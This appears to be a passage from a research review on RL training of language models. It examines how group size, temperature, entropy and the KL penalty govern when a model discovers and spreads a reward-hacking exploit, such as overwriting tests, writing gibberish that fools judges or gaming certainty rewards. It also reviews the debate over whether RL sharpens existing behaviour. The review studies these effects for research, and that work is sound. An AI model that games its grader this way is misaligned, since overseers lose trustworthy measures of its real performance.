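*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of prompts, the group size and the number of steps within a fixed budget of rollouts to separate their effects. The best group size increased with the budget and then levelled off, at about 512 on problems that the model initially solved 30–60% of the time. It levelled off at a smaller size on problems that the model solved at most once in 16 attempts, because many rollouts went to problems that never produced a reward. Even so, larger groups increased the share of hard problems that the model could solve at least once in four attempts, while smaller groups made it more reliable on fewer problems.

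An exploit can earn reward on problems where honest attempts never do. The model would then find the exploit more often with the additional rollouts that Cheng and colleagues describe as wasted, and training would reinforce it strongly wherever it was the only success. Golechha and colleagues enlarged their groups to produce this effect.

Larger groups don't always help. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) kept the total number of rollouts fixed and found practically no difference between 8, 16, 24 and 32 rollouts per prompt. Its algorithm divides advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's, so a group's only success doesn't gain weight as the group grows. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports that more rollouts generally made final performance worse on arithmetic puzzles. *SALT* (2026) suggests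 that returns may diminish because updates from different rollouts overlap and partly cancel, so the number of effectively independent updates stops growing with group size.

A moderately larger group can even work against a rare answer. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often a group changes the model without containing a particular rare answer that would have earned the reward. If μ is the chance that a rollout earns a reward for any reason and τ is the chance that it contains the rare answer, the probability is:

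(1 − τ)^G − (μ − τ)^G − (1 − μ)^G

The first term is the chance that the rare answer doesn't appear. The other two remove the groups in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, because those groups produce no update. The table applies the formula to an exploit with a rate of 0.1% on a problem where 20% of all rollouts earn the reward.

| Group size | Chance of an update without the exploit |
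|---|---|
| 2 | 32% |
| 8 | 82% |
| 32 | 97% |
| 512 | 60% |
| 2,048 | 13% |

Each of these updates reinforces the honest answers that were sampled and can make the exploit less likely. On this problem, increasing the group from 2 to 32 rollouts gives the honest solution more chances to displace the exploit. Only much larger groups reliably include both.

Training results for correct answers show a similar pattern. Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with different group sizes and measured pass@256, the share of problems for which at least one of 256 answers is correct. It fell from 75.0% with groups of 2 to 64.1% with groups of 8, then recovered to 70.1% with groups of 32. The accuracy of a single answer rose throughout, from 36.2% to 39.2%. The model lost more of its rarer solutions with groups of 8 than with groups of 2 or 32.

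Reducing the weight of groups in which many rollouts succeed raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3% with groups of 8. *Knapsack RL* (2025) moves rollouts from easy prompts to extremely hard ones. Both methods shift training toward prompts where success is rare. If the grader on those prompts has a flaw, an exploit competes with the fewest correct solutions there, and neither method can distinguish it from a rare correct solution.

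## Sampling temperature and other settings that widen or narrow the search

More rollouts give a policy more chances to write an exploit. Developers can also change the probability that any one rollout contains one, most directly through the sampling temperature.

### What temperature does to one token

At each position, the model gives every token i in its vocabulary a logit hᵢ, which is a score. The software converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, in which τ is the temperature:

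pᵢ = exp(hᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ/τ)

Sampling at temperature τ = 1 uses the model's own probabilities. As *Let it Calm* (2025) explains, raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable, and lowering it makes them less probable. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is exp((h₁ − h₂)/τ), where h₁ and h₂ are their logits, so changing the temperature from 1 to τ raises that ratio to the power 1/τ.

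Suppose that at temperature 1, a model continues a program honestly with probability 0.999 and writes the first token of an exploit with probability 0.001. The exploit token's probability falls to about 0.00005 at temperature 0.7 and rises to about 0.003 at 1.2, making it roughly sixty times as likely at the higher temperature as at the lower one.

Many developers also use top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches p and discards the rest. Deng and colleagues trained all their models at temperature 0.7 with a top-p of 0.95. When the model chooses between two tokens, those settings discard any token whose probability at temperature 1 is below about 11%, so the exploit token in the example would never appear, however many rollouts the model produced. Their models still found exploits, presumably through a series of fairly likely tokens or at points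 where many tokens competed. Lyu and colleagues used temperature 1 and discarded no tokens. A starting rate therefore applies only to the sampling settings used to measure it.

### Why a best temperature can exist

If an exploit requires three independent choices like the one above, the sixtyfold range becomes more than 200,000-fold. But a higher temperature also makes mistakes more likely in the ordinary tokens the exploit depends on.

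Suppose an exploit requires m unlikely choices and n routine tokens, and that each is a choice between two tokens. Let a be the logit gap against each unlikely choice, b the gap in favour of each correct routine token, and x = 1/τ. The probability of the whole exploit is:

P = [1/(1 + e^(ax))]^m × [1/(1 + e^(−bx))]^n

Raising the temperature lowers x, which increases the first factor and decreases the second. Setting the derivative of ln P to zero gives:

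m × a × u = n × b × w

Here u is the probability of missing an unlikely choice and w is the probability of getting a routine token wrong. Because ln P is concave in x, at most one temperature satisfies this equation, and such a temperature exists whenever nb > ma.

The table applies the formula to two exploits. At temperature 1, each exploit has one unlikely token with a probability of 0.1%, and the model gets each routine token right 99.9% of the time.

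| Temperature | Exploit with 100 routine tokens | Exploit with 1,000 routine tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| 1.0 | 0.09% | 0.04% |
| 1.2 | 0.23% | 0.01% |
| 1.5 | 0.37% | 0.00005% |
| 2.0 | 0.14% | practically 0 |

The best temperature is about 1.5 for the short exploit and 1.0 for the long one. A real model can sample any of thousands of wrong tokens at each position, so mistakes increase faster as the temperature rises, although many of them are harmless. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that an untrained model's performance fell above temperature 1.0 because its text became less coherent.

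A high temperature can corrupt an exploit's routine tokens, but some exploits, such as a lone "{", have almost none. In the gibberish that fools some judges, the corrupted text is the exploit. Exploits with a strict format have many routine tokens to corrupt. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to produce each of their four rewarded features directly, it produced the required structure in 66% of 300 trials and the other three features in 95–100%. The structure was also the only feature that spread slowly in training after onset. A high temperature would probably hinder it most, though Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

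A fixed temperature applies equally to the unlikely choice and to the routine tokens. *Let it Calm* proposes a temperature that starts high and falls as the answer gets longer. If only the unlikely token in the long exploit were sampled at 1.5 and the rest at 1, the exploit's rate would be 0.36%, about ten times the highest rate at any fixed temperature. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) uses the task reward to train the model to choose the temperature at each position, and reports better reasoning than with fixed or scheduled temperatures. With a flawed grader, the model would presumably learn to raise the temperature wherever that leads to exploits.

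### Training at different temperatures

Experiments on training temperature have mostly measured correct answers. *T1* (2025) found that training at a temperature of 1.0 or below often collapsed within a few steps, that 1.2 gave better results, and that much higher temperatures were harmful. That threshold doesn't apply to every training run, since DeepSeek's long run used a temperature of 1.

*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) tested a much wider range with a different algorithm, training Qwen3-4B-Base for 300 steps at temperatures of 0.01, 1 and 4. At 4, the policy stayed random throughout training and its performance suffered. At 0.01, single answers became more accurate but pass@k fell, evidently because rarer solutions had become harder to sample. An undiscovered exploit would probably become harder to sample too.

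Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, varied the temperature in an experiment with a reward that models could easily hack. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems and rewarded it for certainty in its own answers, measured in four ways. The model learned to write short, confident answers that often failed to solve the problem. Average length fell from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100, whereas the same model rewarded using real tests still wrote about 5,300.

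The model collapsed in this way at every temperature. With each of the four measures, final accuracy was lower after training at 1.2 (11.0–12.1%) than at 0.8 (12.8–13.4%). The differences are small, but a higher temperature clearly didn't protect against the collapse. The experiment is little help in understanding discovery, because the model didn't have to find anything rare. Every answer has some level of certainty, so training could favour the more confident ones from the first step.

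The chance of sampling a rare exploit is calculated in the same way as the chance of sampling a rare correct solution, but the best temperature for finding each may differ. A correct solution to a hard problem usually requires many accurate steps, while some exploits take a single line. A temperature that is too high for reasoning may therefore suit a short exploit. It would also make honest attempts fail more often, which increases the advantage of any exploit that still works.

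### Entropy collapse

Training itself narrows the search. Researchers measure the spread of a policy's choices by their entropy, which for one token is:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a choice of 99.9% against 0.1% has an entropy of 0.008. In entropy collapse, the average entropy falls very low as the policy concentrates on a few tokens. *DAPO* (2025), the report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that introduced the GRPO variant of the same name, describes early runs in which the answers sampled for some prompts were nearly identical.

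*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) measured the collapse in entropy in 11 open models from four families, trained with three algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual improvement. Performance R closely followed the curve R = −a × e^H + b, where H is entropy and a and b are fitted constants. On this curve, performance can rise no higher than b − a, which it reaches when entropy is zero.

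According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the collapse in entropy comes mainly from tokens with positive advantages. Most tokens in a rewarded answer were already likely, and reinforcing them leaves less probability for the alternatives.

Entropy collapse also makes a model's output less varied at a given temperature. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a model trained with RLVR had an entropy of 0.22 on a set of competition problems at temperature 0.6. Its temperature had to be raised to 0.9 to roughly match the base model's entropy at 0.6.

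Entropy collapse usually makes the policy less likely to discover an exploit it hasn't yet found. If collapse sharpens every choice as much as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 would, the short exploit's rate falls from 0.09% to 0.005%. With 256 rollouts per step, the average wait for it grows from 4 steps to 76.

Real collapse is less uniform, because the policy concentrates on whatever earned the reward. An exploit that appears in rewarded answers can become more common, as overwriting the tests did when it appeared alongside correct code. An exploit that requires the answer to take a different approach from its first sentence onward is more likely to disappear. If the rewarded answers are exploits, the policy concentrates on those. After training, one of Khalifa and colleagues' models hacked in 85% of its answers at temperature 1 and 96% when it always chose the most probable token.

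Average entropy is a poor guide to whether a model can still reach a particular exploit. Removing a token with a probability of 0.1% changes the entropy at that position by only 0.008 and barely changes the average over a long answer. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that the average also mixes successful answers with failed ones, and reasoning with formatting. In its experiments on a 3-billion-parameter model, entropy did not consistently track reasoning performance.

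### Entropy bonuses and clip-higher

The most direct response to entropy collapse is to add an entropy bonus to the training objective, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices spread out. The bonus favours every alternative token, including nonsensical ones. In *Re:Form* (2025), which trained models to write formally verified software, entropy regularisation destabilised training, which collapsed after about 100 steps.

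*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) uses a more selective method, adding a limited entropy term to each token's advantage. This gives more weight to tokens the model chose when uncertain, without directly training it to be uncertain. The paper found that rare solutions tend to coincide with high entropy. If exploits do too, the method would strengthen rewarded ones more than usual.

DAPO's "clip-higher" raises GRPO's upper clipping limit from 20% to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%. When the software makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, GRPO compares each token's new probability with its probability when sampled. Once a rewarded token's probability has risen by 20%, that token stops contributing to the update. A token at 1% can therefore rise to about 1.2% in a step, while one at 90% has no effective limit, since a 20% increase would take it past 100%.

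If every step raised an exploit token's probability by the maximum allowed, the probability would take 35 steps to go from 0.1% to 50% with the usual setting and 26 with DAPO's. Updates from other tokens can push a probability past this limit. The limit also has no effect when the software makes only one update per batch, because the policy hasn't yet changed when that update is computed.

Clip-higher affects discovery indirectly, through entropy, and can't make the policy sample an exploit that it has never written. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that removing the upper clipping limit raised entropy in mathematics training and removing the lower one reduced it. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reported that clip-higher helped to maintain entropy.

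The benefit of clip-higher for correct answers evidently depends a great deal on the rest of the training setup. In DAPO's experiments with Qwen2.5-32B, adding clip-higher raised the score on AIME 2024 from 36 to 38. verl's *Recipe*, in the documentation for an open training library, shows a rise from 21.8 to 35.6 on the same contest with a model of the same size.

There is less evidence about exploits. Golechha and colleagues changed both the upper limit and the group size, so we don't know how much each contributed. Lyu and colleagues used DAPO's limits in every run, so they had no runs with other limits to compare.

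### The KL penalty

A KL penalty subtracts β times the KL divergence from the expected reward. The divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of each answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives a formula that applies equally to language models. If training runs until it reaches the best possible policy, then for any two answers:

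final probability ratio = reference probability ratio × exp(reward difference / β)

An exploit that starts at 0.1% of answers and earns a reward of 1, when every other answer earns 0, ends at 13% of answers with a penalty weight of β = 0.2 and at 96% with β = 0.1. It reaches half of all answers when β = 1/ln(999), or about 0.14. An exploit that starts at one in a million reaches half when β is about 0.07, so even very rare exploits can become the majority of answers unless the penalty is strong.

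The penalties used in practice are often far weaker. Deng and colleagues used 0.001 in most runs and 0.01 in others, and by this formula neither would prevent a takeover. They don't report how the penalty affected when hacking began. A penalty can still delay hacking, as it did in the sweep by Golechha and colleagues. The formula ignores GRPO's rescaling of rewards, which changes the effective strength of β, and most runs stop long before they reach the best possible policy.

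The penalty for diverging from the reference model also favours exploits in one way. Two answers with the same reward keep the ratio they had in the reference model, so the policy can't completely drop an answer it once produced. A penalty that slows an exploit's growth may therefore also preserve the exploit long enough for it to be discovered later.

Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, a technique called a reference reset. If training reaches the best possible policy between resets, each reset lets the exploit's odds grow by the same factor again. With β = 0.2, the exploit above would rise from 0.1% to 13% before the first reset, then to 96% with further training after it.

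Developers disagree about whether to use the penalty. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 were trained without it, while Kimi K2 was trained with it. DAPO drops it because a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without the penalty, and a coefficient of just 0.0001 prevented the collapse.

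Jin and colleagues tested a penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 alongside their certainty rewards. For one of the four certainty measures, accuracy was 13.0% at step 80 with the penalty and 9.3% at step 200 without it. This comparison exaggerates the benefit because the runs stopped at different steps, and answers still shrank to about 1,460 tokens with the penalty.

### An experiment on temperature and discovery

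No published experiment seems to have varied the training temperature and recorded when a rare exploit first appeared. Deng and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues, and Prime Intellect all kept the temperature fixed. Claims about how temperature affects discovery are therefore inferences from how sampling works.

Researchers could do the first part of a direct test without any training. They could take one starting policy in the test-overwriting environment, draw 300,000 rollouts at each of several temperatures from 0.7 to 1.5 with top-p turned off, and count the rewarded exploits. Even a rate of 0.005% would produce about 15 exploits at a given temperature. They should also count honest successes, because a temperature that makes honest attempts fail changes how strongly training reinforces an exploit.

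The second part would train the policy ten times at each temperature, recording separately when the first rewarded exploit and onset occur. Ten runs would estimate the average wait for the first exploit to within about a third, enough to detect differences as large as those in the example. To separate temperature's effect on discovery from its effect on growth, some runs could switch from 1.2 to 0.7, or the reverse, as soon as the first exploit earned a reward. If temperature matters mainly for discovery, the time from the first exploit to onset should be about the same after either switch.

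## Does reinforcement learning create new behaviour or sharpen what is there?

Reinforcement learning made DeepSeek's pretrained model about five times as accurate on AIME 2024. The model may have learned new methods, or it may have become reliable at methods it had used only occasionally. According to the sharpening thesis, it mostly became more reliable, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) raises the probability of answers the starting model could already sample and adds few or no new ones.

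The thesis has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, training adds nothing, so the starting model could solve any problem the trained model solves if it had enough attempts. The weak version is only that training can't make an answer common if the starting model is very unlikely to produce it even once in as many rollouts as the run samples. Training could still change behaviour a lot under the weak version. In a run of a million rollouts, an answer that starts at one in 100,000 turns up about ten times, and training could make it routine. A researcher who had drawn a thousand samples from the starting model would probably not have seen that answer, and might call it a new ability.

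### Pass@k

Researchers usually test the thesis with pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k for a problem with success rate p. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems. This score is ordinary accuracy at k = 1 and approaches the share of problems the model can solve at all as k grows.

To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n answers to a problem, where n is at least k, and count the correct ones, c. The standard estimator is:

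pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. If 2 of 10 answers are correct and k is 5, then 56 of the 252 possible sets contain no correct answer, and the estimate is 78%. Putting the observed rate of 20% into the first formula gives only 67%, and estimates made this way are too low on average.

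A trained model can win at k = 1 and lose at large k. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, with these success rates before and after training:

| Problems | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30% | 80% |
| 10 | 2% | 20% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

Training has made the model much better at 70 problems and nearly stopped it from solving 20 others. The pass@k scores are then:

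| k | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6% | 50.0% |
| 20 | 69.9% | 69.9% |
| 256 | 89.8% | 70.5% |
| 100,000 | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The trained model is far ahead with a single attempt, the two models are level at about 20 attempts, and the starting model is 19 points ahead at 256. With 100,000 attempts they are level again, because the trained model never completely lost the ability to solve the 20 problems.

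### Starting models that catch up

The best-known evidence for sharpening comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yue, Chen and colleagues. For mathematics, they compared pretrained models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) to versions that other developers had trained using GRPO. They used six benchmarks, from school word problems to competition mathematics, and drew up to 128 samples per problem on some and up to 1,024 on others, including AIME 2024.

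The trained models led at small k, but the starting models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern on programming problems and on mathematics problems with images.

The trained models also solved few problems that the starting models had not. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. In a published list covering part of a programming benchmark, the trained model solved 20 problems, and the starting model had solved 19 of those.

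Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) give figures for a single crossing in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and had the base and trained models each answer 120 AIME problems 512 times.

| k | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

Longer training can further reduce pass@k at large k. When Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the training problems rose from 9.9% in the starting model to 26.1% at step 150 and 42.5% at step 450, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 66.3% and then 64.3%.

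The crossing doesn't always happen, though. The same experiments compared six training algorithms. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six trained models scored slightly above the starting model at k = 256 (96.4–97.4%, against 96.2%). On new problems from the same source as the training data, three of the six matched the starting model or scored slightly higher. These differences are too small to show that training expanded what the model could do, but they don't fit a general rule that training shrinks it.

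Yue and colleagues also tested whether the trained model's reasoning was already available to the starting model by measuring perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each token of a text. The starting model's perplexity was as low on the trained model's answers as on its own more typical answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test covered only two problems and because even a perplexity of 1.2 means that a specific 1,000-token answer has a probability of about 10^-79. Low perplexity shows that the answer is the kind of text the starting model writes, but not how often the model would sample a correct answer of that kind.

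A comparison with distillation, in which a model imitates answers from a stronger one, better supports the view that reinforcement learning sharpens existing behaviour. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model had a pass@k well above its starting model's at every k tested, so pass@k can detect an expansion when one occurs.

### Patterns from pretraining

It is hard to know whether a behaviour is new when the developer hasn't published the pretraining data. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The pretraining data included three sets of worked mathematics solutions, each in a recognisable format. Two sets used code and the third used ordinary prose.

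Reinforcement learning on school word problems quickly made each model write almost entirely in one format, usually within a single pass through the problems. That format wasn't always the one the model used most at the start. One small model began with 62% of its answers in one code format and 28% in another, and ended up using the second. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the first format in the pretraining data, the model settled on the first instead, even though its answers in the second were more accurate at the start, and its final accuracy was lower as a result.

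In the main example, pass@64 fell slightly late in training. A stronger KL penalty kept some answers in another format and held pass@64 steady, with about the same single-answer accuracy. The experiment shows convincingly that training can select among patterns from pretraining. It is weaker evidence on whether training creates new reasoning, because a model can keep an old format while getting better at solving problems within it, as these models did.

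Models also show some of the habits that people associate with reinforcement learning, such as backtracking and verification, before any such training. Zhang and colleagues cite work from 2025 that found this, including a study by Gandhi and colleagues. Yue and colleagues give an example in which a pretrained Qwen2.5-7B calculates that a negative number of residents own four items, notes that this is impossible, and tries another approach.

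*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines a model's internal activity and reaches a similar conclusion. It reports that RLVR improves behaviour by changing the final output distribution, while the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors stay much the same.

### Combining skills

The main evidence against the strong version comes from tasks that combine simpler skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that transform text, for instance by removing repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does. They then trained it with GRPO on problems that showed only the functions' names, and tested it on functions left out of this stage.

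Reinforcement learning on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90% but barely helped with combinations. When training also included pairs, in which one function acts on the output of another, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on chains of three functions and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, though the model had never trained on chains that long. With supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to the pairs, accuracy on chains of three never rose above 2.6%.

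The pass@k curves depended on difficulty. For one or two functions, the trained model's lead shrank as k grew, as Yue and colleagues found. For five functions, the lead grew from 4 points at k = 1 to about 25 at k = 1,024. Yuan and colleagues conclude that sharpening appears mainly on problems that the starting model can already solve, where training provides little incentive to learn anything else.

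The skill also transferred to Countdown, the kind of arithmetic puzzle that Khalifa and colleagues used. Among models that had already learned basic Countdown, training on combinations of text functions raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* trained models on Countdown itself and found that they could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and puzzles whose solutions had structures they hadn't seen.

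Other experiments found much less transfer. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after training but failed in almost all cases when a problem required two of them together. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of three to five algebra problems. Performance improved substantially if the earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains, but not at all if it hadn't, even though the model had every individual skill. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that training on combined tasks improves the separate skills, but training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

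These results are compatible if reinforcement learning works only when the model sometimes produces combined answers that can be rewarded. The model of Yuan and colleagues could solve some two-function problems before reinforcement learning. In *Select and Improve*, a model that had never seen a chain had to combine at least three parts and may have earned almost no reward. No one seems to have tested this explanation by measuring how often each model succeeded before reinforcement learning.

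### Long chains from better steps

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that sharpening can itself produce new abilities. If a problem takes M steps, and each succeeds independently with probability s, the chance of getting them all right is s^M. With ten steps, raising s from 0.5 to 0.9 raises that chance from about 0.1% to about 35%, which makes a full solution about 350 times as likely.

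At the lower rate, 128 attempts would have a 12% chance of containing at least one correct solution, while eight attempts at the higher rate would have a 97% chance. Someone measuring only complete solutions would see what looked like an almost entirely new ability.

Wang and colleagues tested this on four invented rule systems, including a simplified cipher machine and a set of encrypted directions. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models for 100 steps of GRPO on problems with one operation, then tested them on problems with two to five. The starting models had failed some of these test problems in all 128 attempts. The trained models solved 22.6% of those at least an eighth of the time, and their average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%. Success on whole problems correlated strongly with the product of the success rates on the individual steps.

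Training made the Llama and Gemma models noticeably worse at some single operations that they had already mastered, probably because the update reinforces whatever raises the average reward.

Compounding errors can't explain the results of Yuan and colleagues. A model that gets single functions right 90% of the time should get two in a row right 81% of the time and three 73%. Their model, trained on single functions, scored below 25% on two and near zero on three. In more than half of its failures on three-function problems, it ignored the combination, for example by analysing only one function. It could apply single functions reliably but didn't tend to chain them. The problems used by Wang and colleagues mostly repeat the same kind of operation, so their models may have needed only greater accuracy.

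### Shortcuts absent from pretraining

Researchers can test novelty more strictly by generating all of a model's pretraining data themselves. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model on chains of symbol replacements. One rule might replace "ae" with "c" and another "bc" with "a". The reinforcement learning task was to reduce a long string to a target symbol within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying the rules one at a time took too many tokens, so the model had to find shortcuts.

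Even with 1,024 attempts per problem, the starting model solved only 17.5% of the 80 test problems and none of the 32 in the two hardest groups. After GRPO, the model could solve such problems reliably within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge several rules into one step, such as replacing "bae" with "a". Pretraining included no merged steps as training actions. They became common only after about 5,000 iterations and more common than single-rule steps at about 12,500, so a shorter experiment would have made it look as if training only strengthened existing steps.

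Abdulsalam and colleagues graded only the format and the final symbol, so an invalid shortcut could also earn the reward. Supervised fine-tuning on successful answers produced many invalid shortcuts because it trained the model to copy every step of those answers, valid or not. GRPO also trained the model on the failures in each group, so steps that were more common in failures than in successes became less likely.

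Qwen3-4B gave a similar result when trained to simplify logic circuits. After training, 16 attempts were enough to reach compact solutions that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024.

This is good evidence against the strong version for any practical number of attempts, but it doesn't refute the weak version. The model must have sampled the first valid merged steps before training could reinforce them, and each was a small departure from what it already did. The token limit also created much of the difficulty. With a higher limit, the starting model might have solved many of the same problems one rule at a time.

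### Where the gain lies

Zhang and colleagues changed how the starting model writes and measured how much of the improvement from training each change recovered. In their main run, training had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems, with 16 answers per problem.

The first test used power sampling, a literal form of sharpening that draws whole answers in proportion to their original probability raised to a power, here the fourth. An answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. On MATH500, this recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from RLVR in three pairs of models. On AIME, it did no better overall than always choosing the most probable next token. RLVR therefore does more than exaggerate the starting model's preferences. This is compatible with the sharpening thesis, because a reward can favour a correct answer that started out less likely than a wrong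 one. Power sampling also worked poorly for long answers, and the share that never reached a final answer rose from 12% to 22%.

Next, they ran the two models side by side and compared each model's most probable token at every position. If these differed, they used the trained model's choice. Otherwise, they sampled from the starting model as usual. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, but this recovered 90.5% of the gain.

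| Method | Correct on one attempt | Correct within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Starting model, forced to write "Wait" at set points | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Starting model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same opening, with the starting model's own top token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Trained model's token wherever the models disagree | 18.4% | 43.3% |
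| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

Forcing only the first word of the starting model's response recovered 35% of the gain. The trained model nearly always opens with "Alright", and opening the same way seems to put the starting model into a style of reasoning it already has. This part of the gain fits the sharpening thesis very well.

Later choices contributed more, adding 5.2 points after the same opening. Using the starting model's most likely token at those positions added only 1.5 points, so most of the benefit came from the trained model's specific choices rather than from less random sampling. The trained model writes "Wait" much more often than the starting model, but inserting the word by rule lowered accuracy. In answers to 19 problems that the starting model had always failed, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

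The trained model generally differed most from the starting model where the starting model was already unsure, so training seems mostly to settle open choices between single tokens. These choices add up over a whole answer. The trained model supplied about 250 tokens in each of the successful answers that Zhang and colleagues examined. If the starting model had an even chance of making each choice, it would make all 250 about once in 10^75 attempts. Many of the changes don't affect the result, so the chance of an equally good answer is far higher, but the calculation shows how modest changes at single tokens could produce answers that the starting model would hardly ever write.

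The mixed method also solved 67.5% of the problems at k = 256, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the starting one. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, while its lead over the starting model narrowly misses significance. The result suggests that the trained model had learned useful choices that didn't show up in its own pass@256 because its answers had become less varied.

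### New solutions behind a falling score

Pass@k can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems, if it stops being able to solve a larger number of others. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems during training. Early on, Qwen2.5-Math-7B became able to solve some problems it had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number that it could solve before.

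They attribute this to updates on problems the model can already solve in some attempts. If one of eight rollouts is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about 10^-15. Further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it still makes the model's answers less varied. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the data, average accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

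Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, and pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the starting model's. With no correct answers to reinforce, these updates could only make the sampled wrong answers less likely. Correct answers can evidently become more likely before the model has sampled one. Standard GRPO would not improve the model on these problems, because the advantages are all zero when every rollout fails.

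*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a similar reconciliation. Models rely heavily on features they already have and improve disproportionately on easy problems. Learning hard problems can expand what a model solves, but it also makes the model forget easier ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the problems most at risk of being lost are those the starting model rarely solves, like the 20 lost problems in the worked example.

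Earlier fine-tuning may matter too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretraining checkpoint and raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper suggests that sharpening occurs when the model has already seen solutions to the same questions in supervised fine-tuning. This can't be the full explanation, since Yue and colleagues' mathematics models also went directly from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Their pass@k curves often crossed beyond k = 32, so a gain in pass@32 doesn't rule out a later crossing.

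### Luck, benchmarks and what counts as absent

When k is large, a model is more likely to get a problem right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing uniformly would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Luck probably helps the starting model more than the trained model, because the starting model spreads its guesses more widely. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the starting model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts, compared with 8.0 for the trained model.

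To test whether lucky guesses explained the result, Yue and colleagues removed AIME problems that a model could occasionally answer without any reasoning. That left 18 of the 30, and the curves looked much the same. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest remaining problems. The starting model had at least one valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. Luck therefore doesn't explain the general result, though these numbers are very small.

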